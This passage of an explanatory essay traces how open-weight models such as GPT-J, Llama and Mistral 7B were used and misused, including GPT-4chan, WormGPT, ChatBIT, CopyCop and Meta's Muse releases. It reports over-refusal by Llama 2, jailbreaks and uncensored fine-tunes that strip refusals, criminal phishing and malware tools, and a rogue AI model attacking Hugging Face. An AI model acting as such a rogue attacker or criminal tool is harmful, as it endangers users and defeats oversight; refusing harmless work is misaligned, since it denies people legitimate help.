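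The group did not think everything should be public. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group weighed its major releases carefully but could not give the same scrutiny to every conversation on an open server. In 2022, Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a safety company with a policy of keeping hazardous findings private.

### Stories, assistants and a Japanese model

Fiction was again among the first uses. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories, opened in June 2021, within a few months of AI Dungeon introducing its crude filter. It began with a version of GPT-Neo fine-tuned on fiction and soon moved to GPT-J. It also published Genji, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on Japanese stories. Because the weights were public, writers who disliked OpenAI's rules now had an alternative. NovelAI encrypted its users' stories, which protected the many people whom AI Dungeon's filter would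 have wrongly flagged, but also prevents outsiders from knowing how much of the abusive material from AI Dungeon moved there.

By 2023, developers were using the same models to make assistants. In March, the data company Databricks released Dolly, made by fine-tuning the almost two-year-old GPT-J on instructions and answers. Databricks presented the result as a sign that following instructions does not require the newest or largest model. In the same month, the company Together released OpenChatKit, a chatbot made by fine-tuning GPT-NeoX-20B on 43 million examples of instructions and conversation. Together also used examples for recognising when a conversation needs moderation, which shows that people with the weights can add restrictions as well as remove them.

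These products show that the open release had a real benefit, though it made more difference to some than to others. Databricks could have built a demonstration on another open model, and businesses that only wanted an assistant could rent a better one from OpenAI. NovelAI had no substitute in 2021 for what its customers wanted. Its models and GPT-4chan are also more relevant to the strong claim than Dolly is, because nobody had put them through alignment tuning.

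### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains new papers on YouTube, released a video about what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. According to Mellor (2022), *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, the data consisted of 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Other people had already collected and published it.

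Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ as if they were people. They wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours, according to The Gradient. Users were confused at first. How often the bots posted, all over the board, seems to have given them away more than their writing did. Kilcher told The Verge that people had mostly wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was turning up in every thread. 4chan eventually blocked him.

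Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face, by then a large library of models, along with code for running it on a server, but he withheld the code for the bots. He had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company could not yet restrict access to a single model. After researchers complained, it hurriedly built a way to do so and restricted the model, then soon disabled downloads altogether. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and several people had posted copies elsewhere.

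Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm, that bots and vile language were normal on /pol/, and that anyone could do the same with GPT-2, the original GPT-J or even a simple text-matching program. He also thought the model could help researchers. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, agreed that it could help research, for instance on detecting hate speech, but pointed out that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for a copy. Kurenkov thought that a finished model saved work for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot, and that it was absurd to ask for proof of harm within days of release.

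Both have a point about the marginal effect. The data and GPT-J were already public, so a skilled person could have repeated Kilcher's work, although it took him about three months. Someone who could program but knew little about AI would have gained much more. Kurenkov also took the 1,400 downloads as a sign that most of the interest was not academic, though the count alone can't show that.

Kilcher's other argument was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. The test uses false beliefs that models learn from human writing, so a model that has forgotten some of what it learned will score closer to random guessing and appear to improve. Kurenkov suggested that fine-tuning GPT-J on random characters would probably have raised its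 score even more.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists signatories from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and many universities. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech. They objected mainly to Kilcher using the model to post hateful comments while hiding that a bot was writing them, and said his actions "deserve censure". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" of a mass letter against a single independent researcher.

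The clearest harm to an identifiable person was the transphobic abuse that people, rather than the bots, directed at Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher who had been among the first to criticise the project. Kilcher condemned the abuse. The bots added some hatred to a board already full of it. Their effect on readers was probably small, but nobody measured it. Like AI Dungeon, the episode also counts against the idea that a base model is aligned by default, because GPT-J imitated /pol/ as readily as NovelAI's version imitated a novelist.

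### What the seller of WormGPT claimed

A year later, the seller of WormGPT, a product for criminals, said that it used GPT-J. Sancho and Ciancaglini, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, trace WormGPT to a March 2023 post on Hack Forums, an English-language site with a busy trade in hacking tools. The service went on sale in June for €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000. The seller, who called himself Last, offered it as an alternative to ChatGPT "that lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He also told a forum user that its malware would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs.

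Krebs on Security (2023) traced Last's old usernames to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who said that about 200 customers had paid and that other programmers had done most of the work. He said WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch, but he would not discuss where its models came from. In a July 2023 forum thread that SOCRadar later described, the developer also named GPT-J and said the extra training data came from several sources, with a focus on malware.

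Security Affairs quotes the security company SlashNext, which had gained access to WormGPT, as also saying that the tool was based on GPT-J. But none of these accounts describes an outsider examining the weights or the training data, and the advertisements mentioned "multiple AI models". Sancho and Ciancaglini judged that WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on offer at Hack Forums. GPT-J is the best available answer to what WormGPT ran on, but the evidence comes largely from the man selling it.

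### What testers found

In the best-known test of WormGPT, SlashNext's researchers asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. They called the result "remarkably persuasive", as The Record reported in *By criminals, for criminals*. SlashNext sells protection against such emails and didn't try this one on potential victims, and some readers of Krebs on Security thought it had all the usual marks of a scam. The test shows that WormGPT would write a fraudulent email on request, but not that the email would work better than one from a person or from ChatGPT.

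Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic attempt in *Malla*, which studied 14 services that sold language models for crime and obtained nine of them. The researchers paid for access through a WormGPT website but received nothing, and other buyers reported the same on underground forums. The researchers could therefore rate the malware and phishing emails that rival services produced, but not WormGPT's. The seller's promise about antivirus programs remains unverified.

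Lin, Liao and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They checked the amounts against the advertised prices, but the 57 payments in one of the currencies averaged only about $27, well below the price of a month's access. People evidently paid for WormGPT, but it is unclear how many of them got a working tool, and none of these investigations traced a fraud or infection to it.

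Morais told Krebs on Security that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it was no different from other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Research on the wider market supports him. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that criminals talked mostly about ChatGPT and how to get around its limits, and that several of WormGPT's rivals were probably ChatGPT with a different interface. Lin, Liao and colleagues identified eight models behind the services and free projects they could examine. GPT-J was not among them, and OpenAI's models were the most common target. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reported that many users of crime forums were sceptical of such tools.

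Criminals also turned to GPT-J, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, because companies kept improving their safeguards and jailbreaks worked less often. OpenAI could block a prompt or close an account, but nobody could do either to a downloaded copy of GPT-J. In 2023 this advantage was small because ChatGPT was better and easy enough to trick. It would grow if closed services became hard to misuse while open models improved. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2025 experienced forum users were already teaching others how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT.

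### The end of WormGPT and the afterlife of its name

WormGPT's owner, Morais, started restricting it within weeks. By August 2023, he said the service refused requests about murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime, among other things, and that he wanted people to see it as uncensored rather than criminal. He was still promoting its malware on a more serious crime forum. Morais had been careless with his usernames, and Krebs on Security published his name on 8 August. He announced the end of the project the same day and blamed the media attention, but GPT-J remained available.

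Payments continued for another month, and other tools went on to use the same name. SOCRadar found no verifiable link between Morais and the later WormGPT sites. In February 2026, someone claimed to have leaked the records of 19,000 users of one of those sites. Information Security Buzz described variants that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Another, WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got it to write a working script that encrypts a victim's PDF files. WormGPT 4's makers will not say what model it uses, and the test is not evidence of what the 2023 tool or GPT-J could do.

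## Llama: from a leak to a widely used family of models

Meta, the owner of Facebook, could afford to train a model as good as the full GPT-3, which EleutherAI's volunteers never could. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a set of four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained them on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Longer training costs the developer more, but it gives users a model that performs unusually well for its size. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the full GPT-3, which has more than ten times as many parameters, on most tasks.

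### A week of controlled access

Meta published the code for LLaMA but gave the weights only to approved applicants. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and industry laboratories could apply for them, for non-commercial use only. This arrangement lasted about a week, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. On 3 March, a torrent of the models appeared on 4chan. A torrent lets people download files from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Instructions soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. One user there proposed adding the link to Meta's own page to save the company bandwidth.

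Vice described the Llama leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. It sent takedown requests to GitHub and other sites, but these had no effect on the copies already circulating.

On 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how Meta had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They complained that Meta had barely checked its applicants (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They also warned that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (quoted in MediaPost, *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*).

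The senators could point to little actual misuse. HeySoCal mentions two of their examples: people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations, and misinformation from Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot made from LLaMA. Their best evidence was a comparison with ChatGPT. When asked for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. But GPT-J, which had been public for two years, had no training to refuse either, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of alignment tuning than of what the leak added.

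VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told a staff meeting that Meta was still committed to open science. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who wanted it.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

The best-known early projects with LLaMA tuned it to behave like ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca on 13 March, ten days after the leak. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had one of OpenAI's tuned models produce more like them. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them, which took three hours on eight data-centre graphics cards and cost less than $100.

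Five of the students who had built Alpaca compared its answers with those of the OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. The students called this a preliminary test and published some of Alpaca's mistakes, such as giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Stanford took the public demonstration down after about a week because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but the data and code stayed online.

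Researchers at Berkeley and other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. They used GPT-4 instead of human judges to score several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which led to the claim that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The researchers described the test as non-scientific, but people who repeated the number often left that out.

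Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed what was wrong with such tests in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations improved little or not at all over the base models, except on tasks common in the imitation data. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the raters often didn't notice that the content was wrong. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding examples.

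Vicuna's developers found much the same gap in their own later work. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 47% and the model behind the free ChatGPT scored 70%. Vicuna scored 52%, closing less than a quarter of the gap.

So these projects showed that a few hundred dollars could turn a base model into a usable assistant, though not that it could reproduce ChatGPT. This is a real benefit of having the weights. The leak's contribution is less clear. Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta had meant to approve, and could have made Alpaca without the leak. But to respect Meta's licence, both groups published their models as sets of differences from LLaMA's weights, and without the leak most people would not have had the original weights needed to reconstruct the models.

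Alpaca and Vicuna are poor evidence for the strong claim, because they show that people quickly became dissatisfied with an untuned LLaMA. Both also inherited some of OpenAI's tuning through the answers they were trained to imitate. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT made LLaMA's output less toxic, although nobody had trained the imitations separately for safety. Others soon removed the refusals from such data to make uncensored versions.

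### LLaMA on a laptop

At first, running even the smallest LLaMA model took a powerful graphics card. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a post by a user who had loaded it using about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which only the most expensive gaming cards had.

On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor. He said he had put it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly, but it did. It relied mainly on storing the weights less precisely. LLaMA's weights took up 16 bits each, so the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 13 gigabytes. Gerganov's program divided the weights into blocks of 32, stored each weight as one of 16 possible values (4 bits), and added one scaling number per block. This reduced the model to about 4 gigabytes, and the largest LLaMA from 120 gigabytes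 to under 40.

Compressing the weights to lower precision made the models only slightly worse. On text from Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 5.91 to 6.16. The compressed 13-billion-parameter model scored 5.39. It predicted text better than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model and used only a little over half as much memory. Within days someone had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token.

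GPT-NeoX-20B had been free too, but few people owned the hardware to run it. With llama.cpp, a student or a small clinic could try a good model without buying anything or sending text to an outside company. This also made misuse harder to trace, because a spammer with a laptop no longer had to rent a server.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, this time publishing each base model alongside a version tuned for chat. Users could download both after giving a few details and accepting the licence, so Llama 2 is one of the few releases that let them compare the same model with and without its developer's alignment tuning.

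Meta made that comparison itself. In one test, it gave the models prompts designed to draw out hateful statements about minority groups, and a classifier checked the results. The largest base model wrote toxic text about 25% of the time and its tuned version almost never, though the test measured only how the models respond to such provocation. Meta had deliberately left toxic pages in the training data, partly so that the model could learn to recognise hate speech. It advised developers to deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning, so even Meta didn't consider its base models aligned by default.

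The tuned version had the opposite fault and refused many harmless requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues gave the largest chat model 250 harmless questions, many of which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It fully refused 38% of them. A developer who wanted fewer refusals could go back to the base model and tune it differently.

Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release needed separate permission. The licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve a rival language model. A separate policy banned uses including fraud, malware, disinformation, espionage and military use.

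The later versions mostly kept this pattern. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and in July Llama 3.1 included a model with 405 billion parameters. Starting with Llama 3.1, users could train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Llama 3.3, in December, was an exception because Meta published only a tuned version. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and its licence gave no rights to developers based in the European Union.

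### Who used it

Meta put total Llama downloads at 30 million in September 2023, almost 350 million in August 2024, 650 million in December 2024, and 1.2 billion in April 2025. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* repeats the best-known figure, the one billion that Zuckerberg announced in March 2025. All of these figures come from Meta alone, and at least some include derivatives that other people made. If they are right, the total grew by nearly four million a day between December and March. Much of that traffic was probably automated, since it is hard to believe that so many people were choosing to download a model.

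Named users are better evidence. In August 2024, Meta listed AT&T, DoorDash, Goldman Sachs, Nomura, Shopify, Spotify and Zoom among Llama's users. Most of the details also come from Meta, such as a 33% improvement in AT&T's search-related answers for customer service. But some companies have confirmed their use independently. Zoom had said in 2023 that its assistant used Llama 2 alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Spotify's researchers described fine-tuning a small Llama model to explain in a sentence why a listener might like a recommended song. In some cases, listeners were up to four times as likely to click when they saw these explanations.

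These uses are fairly ordinary, and Zoom's mix of suppliers suggests that a closed model could have done much of the work. The Space Llama project, which the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced in April 2025, did need the weights. It put a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on a computer aboard the International Space Station so that astronauts could search technical documents without a connection to Earth.

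The US government became a user as well. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, could use Llama. Meta was making an exception to its ban on military use, and it later extended the exception to several American allies. Oracle was working on a system to help aircraft mechanics find information in maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code and analyse data. In September 2025, the US government's purchasing agency added Llama to its list of approved AI tools, though this does not show how many agencies used it.

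### ChatBIT

Three days before Meta opened Llama to the American military, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were already using it. Its reporters James Pomfret and Jessie Pang had found a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions about military matters and processing intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

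The link to Llama is strong because ChatBIT's developers identified it as the model they used. Their results are much less certain. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. The figure resembles the one claimed for Vicuna, which did not hold up under closer testing. They also did not say whether anyone in the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service.

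Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules. It also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, pointed out that ChatBIT's training data contained about 100,000 military dialogues, which she called a drop in the ocean.

Meta was probably right about the marginal effect. By mid-2024, Chinese companies had published good open models of their own, so a Chinese laboratory without Llama could easily have started from one of those. The case shows a more serious weakness in the licence. Its ban on military use did not stop the PLA, although it kept out American contractors, who faced legal risk if they broke it, until Meta exempted them.

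### CopyCop

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes stories against Ukraine and Western governments on websites that pose as news outlets. In 2024, the security company Recorded Future found that its operators had accidentally left instructions to a language model in some articles, such as one to rewrite a text with a conservative slant. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, from September 2025, counted more than 300 new sites that year. The company thought that John Mark Dougan, an American who had fled to Moscow, very likely ran them with support from Russian military intelligence. It also reported new evidence that CopyCop was generating text with uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines instead of using a Western AI company's service.

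This link is weaker than the one for ChatBIT, because it depends on an outside investigator's analysis of people who were trying to hide. Recorded Future considered the network's impact significant compared with other Russian operations. Some of its stories drew many reactions from ordinary social media users, and a few had entered mainstream political debate. But the network typically told these stories through deepfakes, long dossiers and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which friendly influencers then spread. Llama seems to have been used mainly to fill the websites with enough articles to look genuine, and nobody has measured how much those articles contributed to the network's impact.

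CopyCop was already publishing machine-written articles before Llama 3 existed, but with Llama 3 its operators gained a model that no company could stop them from using. Meta does not seem to have responded publicly to the finding. Its policy forbids disinformation, but the company has no practical way to enforce that against anonymous users in Moscow.

EleutherAI had argued in 2021 that secrecy could not stop well-funded actors and that the public would adapt to cheap propaganda. CopyCop fits the first claim, since it had Russian state support and could have found another model. It is less reassuring about whether the public would adapt.

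### Meta closes its best model and opens another

Meta was at its most enthusiastic about openness in July 2024. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) presented the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the first open model at the frontier. Zuckerberg also explained that Meta could afford to release it because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

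By then, Llama 4 had disappointed many developers. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the benchmarks, according to *Life After Llama*. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and rebuilt its AI division around him.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. People could use it in Meta's products, and a few selected partners could connect their software to it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In July, Meta shut down the service that let developers use Llama on its servers, as IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) reported.

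Wang later gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that early in training the model had reached high-risk levels in some areas, particularly biology (quoted in TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as probably high-risk before safeguards. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) placed the model within safe margins on every catastrophic risk the company had measured, but that judgement applied to Muse Spark inside Meta's own service, which has separate guardrails that someone with the weights could leave out.

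Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* reported that Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and suggested that it was preparing to compete more directly with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety and profit both favoured a closed model in April, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

On 10 August, Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models with open weights. It also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Meta had trained Glimmer to imitate the larger Muse Spark. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Glimmer would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but that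 Meta had reduced this to less than 20, partly with the kind of compression that Gerganov's program had made popular. Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, has none of Llama's restrictions on use.

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The main one is the balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects widely available models to improve computer security in the same way, by helping people find and fix flaws everywhere. He mentions Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to deal with a security incident. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) adds that the attacker was a rogue OpenAI model, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model because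 closed ones restrict security work. The incident is a good example of defenders benefiting from openness, though it did not involve Llama.

Much like txrx0000, Zuckerberg trusts people who pursue their own goals and check one another, but the two disagree about tuning. Zuckerberg defends a version of the modest claim. He objects to companies that impose their own values on a model, but he wants developers to align each personal agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits.

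The lawyer example doesn't address Amodei's worry about biology, where attackers may move much faster than defenders. On that risk, Zuckerberg argues that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments should control physical materials and speed up the approval of cures. He writes that the strategy should change if harmful cases appear. A company could do that with a model on its own servers, but it would be too late for weights already published, as Blumenthal and Hawley had told him in 2023.

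He also has national and commercial reasons. He wants American open models to overtake Chinese ones and asks the US government to loosen limits on training data and on learning from other companies' models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after several of its models had fallen short of its rivals'. Zuckerberg did accept one new limit on himself, which lets Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

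Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, as promised. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta gave it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without outside guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Three days earlier, Meta had announced its more advanced Muse Wonder models, which it is keeping closed. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its best technology because of security and performance concerns, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

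The new licence is stricter than Llama's for companies that want to sell access to the model. They need a separate agreement once their yearly revenue passes $20 million, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The model is also hard for individuals to run because it needs about a terabyte of memory. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts the price of four suitable Macs at roughly $38,000. Most people will have to use the smaller Glimmer or rent the larger model from a hosting company, which can monitor them.

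## Mistral 7B: a release with no restrictions and no moderation

Ten weeks after Meta published Llama 2 with a list of banned uses, the French start-up Mistral published a better small model with no such list. Former employees of Google's DeepMind and Meta had founded the company a few months earlier. In late September 2023, it posted a magnet link, which starts a torrent download, on Twitter. Someone had leaked the first Llama by torrent, whereas Mistral chose to release its own model that way. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the files would stay available as long as one person kept sharing them, so not even Mistral could withdraw them.

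Mistral AI explained the release in *Mistral 7B* (2023), a post dated 27 September. It had put the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) summarised as having no restrictions beyond attribution. Unlike Llama 2's terms, the licence had no limit on very large companies and no bans on malware or military use.

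The model had 7.3 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral ran. *Mistral 7B*, the company's technical paper (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023), estimated that the model reasoned about as well as a Llama 2 more than three times its size. On tests of factual knowledge, it matched a model only 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model has less room to store facts.

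Mistral published a base model and Instruct, a version fine-tuned on instruction data that anyone could download from Hugging Face. It described Instruct as a quick demonstration. People who compared answers on a public website, without knowing which model wrote them, preferred Instruct to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in 55% of about 9,000 votes.

### How close it came to the strong claim

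Of the four releases, Mistral 7B comes closest to what txrx0000 asked for. Mistral neither held the model back, as OpenAI and Meta had at first done with theirs, nor tuned it for safety. EleutherAI's GPT-J fit the request better in one respect, because it came only as a base model. But GPT-J was much weaker, and EleutherAI had publicly argued that it was safe to release, while Mistral announced its model without mentioning safety tests.

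Mistral AI's reasons were different from txrx0000's, though. Its *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) called community development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". The company wanted developers to choose their own guardrails and tone instead of accepting those of a closed service, and it expected outsiders to audit open models for flaws. These reasons only require the people who build on a base model to make good choices, not the model itself to share humanity's values, so they are closer to Howard's argument.

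Mistral 7B is also limited as evidence for txrx0000's argument, which concerns models that have learned only from human writing, because Mistral does not disclose what its models learned from. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. In November 2023, Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter by one of the researchers behind Zephyr, mentioned a rumour that Mistral 7B was really a Llama 2 trained further on GPT-4's output. It offered no evidence, but outsiders can't easily check the rumour without the training data.

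### Röttger's questions

Within days, Paul Röttger, the researcher who had measured Llama 2's excessive refusals, published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and how to bring back racial segregation, and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. 404 Media got similar answers in its own tests, but found the model inconsistent. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, yet refused to tell a user how to beat his wife and advised him to see a therapist.

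404 Media attributed these answers to the base model, but they more likely came from Instruct, since a base model hasn't been trained to refuse or to recommend a therapist. If so, the best-known evidence about "unmoderated" Mistral comes from a tuned model whose developer had made no particular effort to get it to refuse.

Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety. Either the company had not tested the model's safety or it had decided not to publish the results, and he thought a well-funded developer owed the public an explanation. Mistral did add a notice that Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism", but only after Röttger had posted his findings, according to 404 Media. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* has a similar notice for the base model.

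Some of Mistral's defenders liked the lack of safety restrictions that others disliked. They belonged to a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible and regards such restrictions as an obstacle. A reader of Slashdot (2023) argued more convincingly that Hugging Face was already full of uncensored models and that anyone could make another from public weights. Advocates of open source also argue that the models' harmful answers repeat what is already on the internet. 404 Media granted this but pointed out that someone who asks Google how to kill his wife sees a domestic violence hotline first.

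### Who should add the guardrails

A week after the release, Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch said "It was not a mistake," according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. He thought the safest approach was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He held that application makers are responsible for the safety of their applications, and that Mistral's job is to supply the tools.

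That division of labour is sensible for a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. It works less well for someone who downloads the model and runs it at home, because there is no separate application maker to add the guardrails.

In October, Mistral did propose a system prompt, text that the application puts before the user's question, to tell the model to be careful and avoid harmful content. Jiang and colleagues reported that Instruct then declined all 175 unsafe requests they tried. The prompt made the model slightly less useful, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58. But the model still explained how to "kill" a Linux process, a harmless request that Llama 2 refused with its own safety prompt.

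An outside test found the guardrail less reliable. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) gave 15 tuned models 100 short, plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a working phishing email, and three trained annotators labelled each answer. Without a system prompt, Instruct answered nearly half of the requests unsafely. Mistral's prompt reduced this to 10%, but Mistral had reported no failures on its own questions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers with or without the prompt.

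The same test supports the Slashdot reader. Three other open models did worse than Instruct, including a later version of Databricks' Dolly, which answered 69% of the requests unsafely. Open assistants that would answer such requests therefore already existed, and Mistral released a more capable one under a licence that let any business use it.

### How Hugging Face made Zephyr

Zephyr, the best-documented derivative of Mistral 7B, began as a conversation over coffee. Park (2023), in *Model*, reproduces an account by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Wolf says two colleagues, Lewis Tunstall in Bern and Edward Beeching in Lyon, decided to tune Mistral 7B with a new method from Stanford. They found suitable data published by a team at Tsinghua University in China. A handful of colleagues joined them, and by the end of October they had released the model with a paper, the code and the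 data.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe two stages of training in *Zephyr*. In the first, they fine-tuned the base model on conversations written by GPT-3.5. A model trained on the full collection of 1.47 million conversations tended to begin its replies by saying that it had no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. The team filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

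The second stage used 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that various models had written and GPT-4 had scored. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three at random. The Stanford method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then changes the weights to make the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers wider than it was after the first stage. Both answers can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further, as happened with Zephyr. Unlike OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, DPO needs no separate reward model and no new outputs during training. Hugging Face also used GPT-4's scores where OpenAI had used human rankings.

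Each training run took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards. Renting these at 2023 prices would have cost at most a few hundred dollars per run, not counting failed attempts or what others had paid to create the data.

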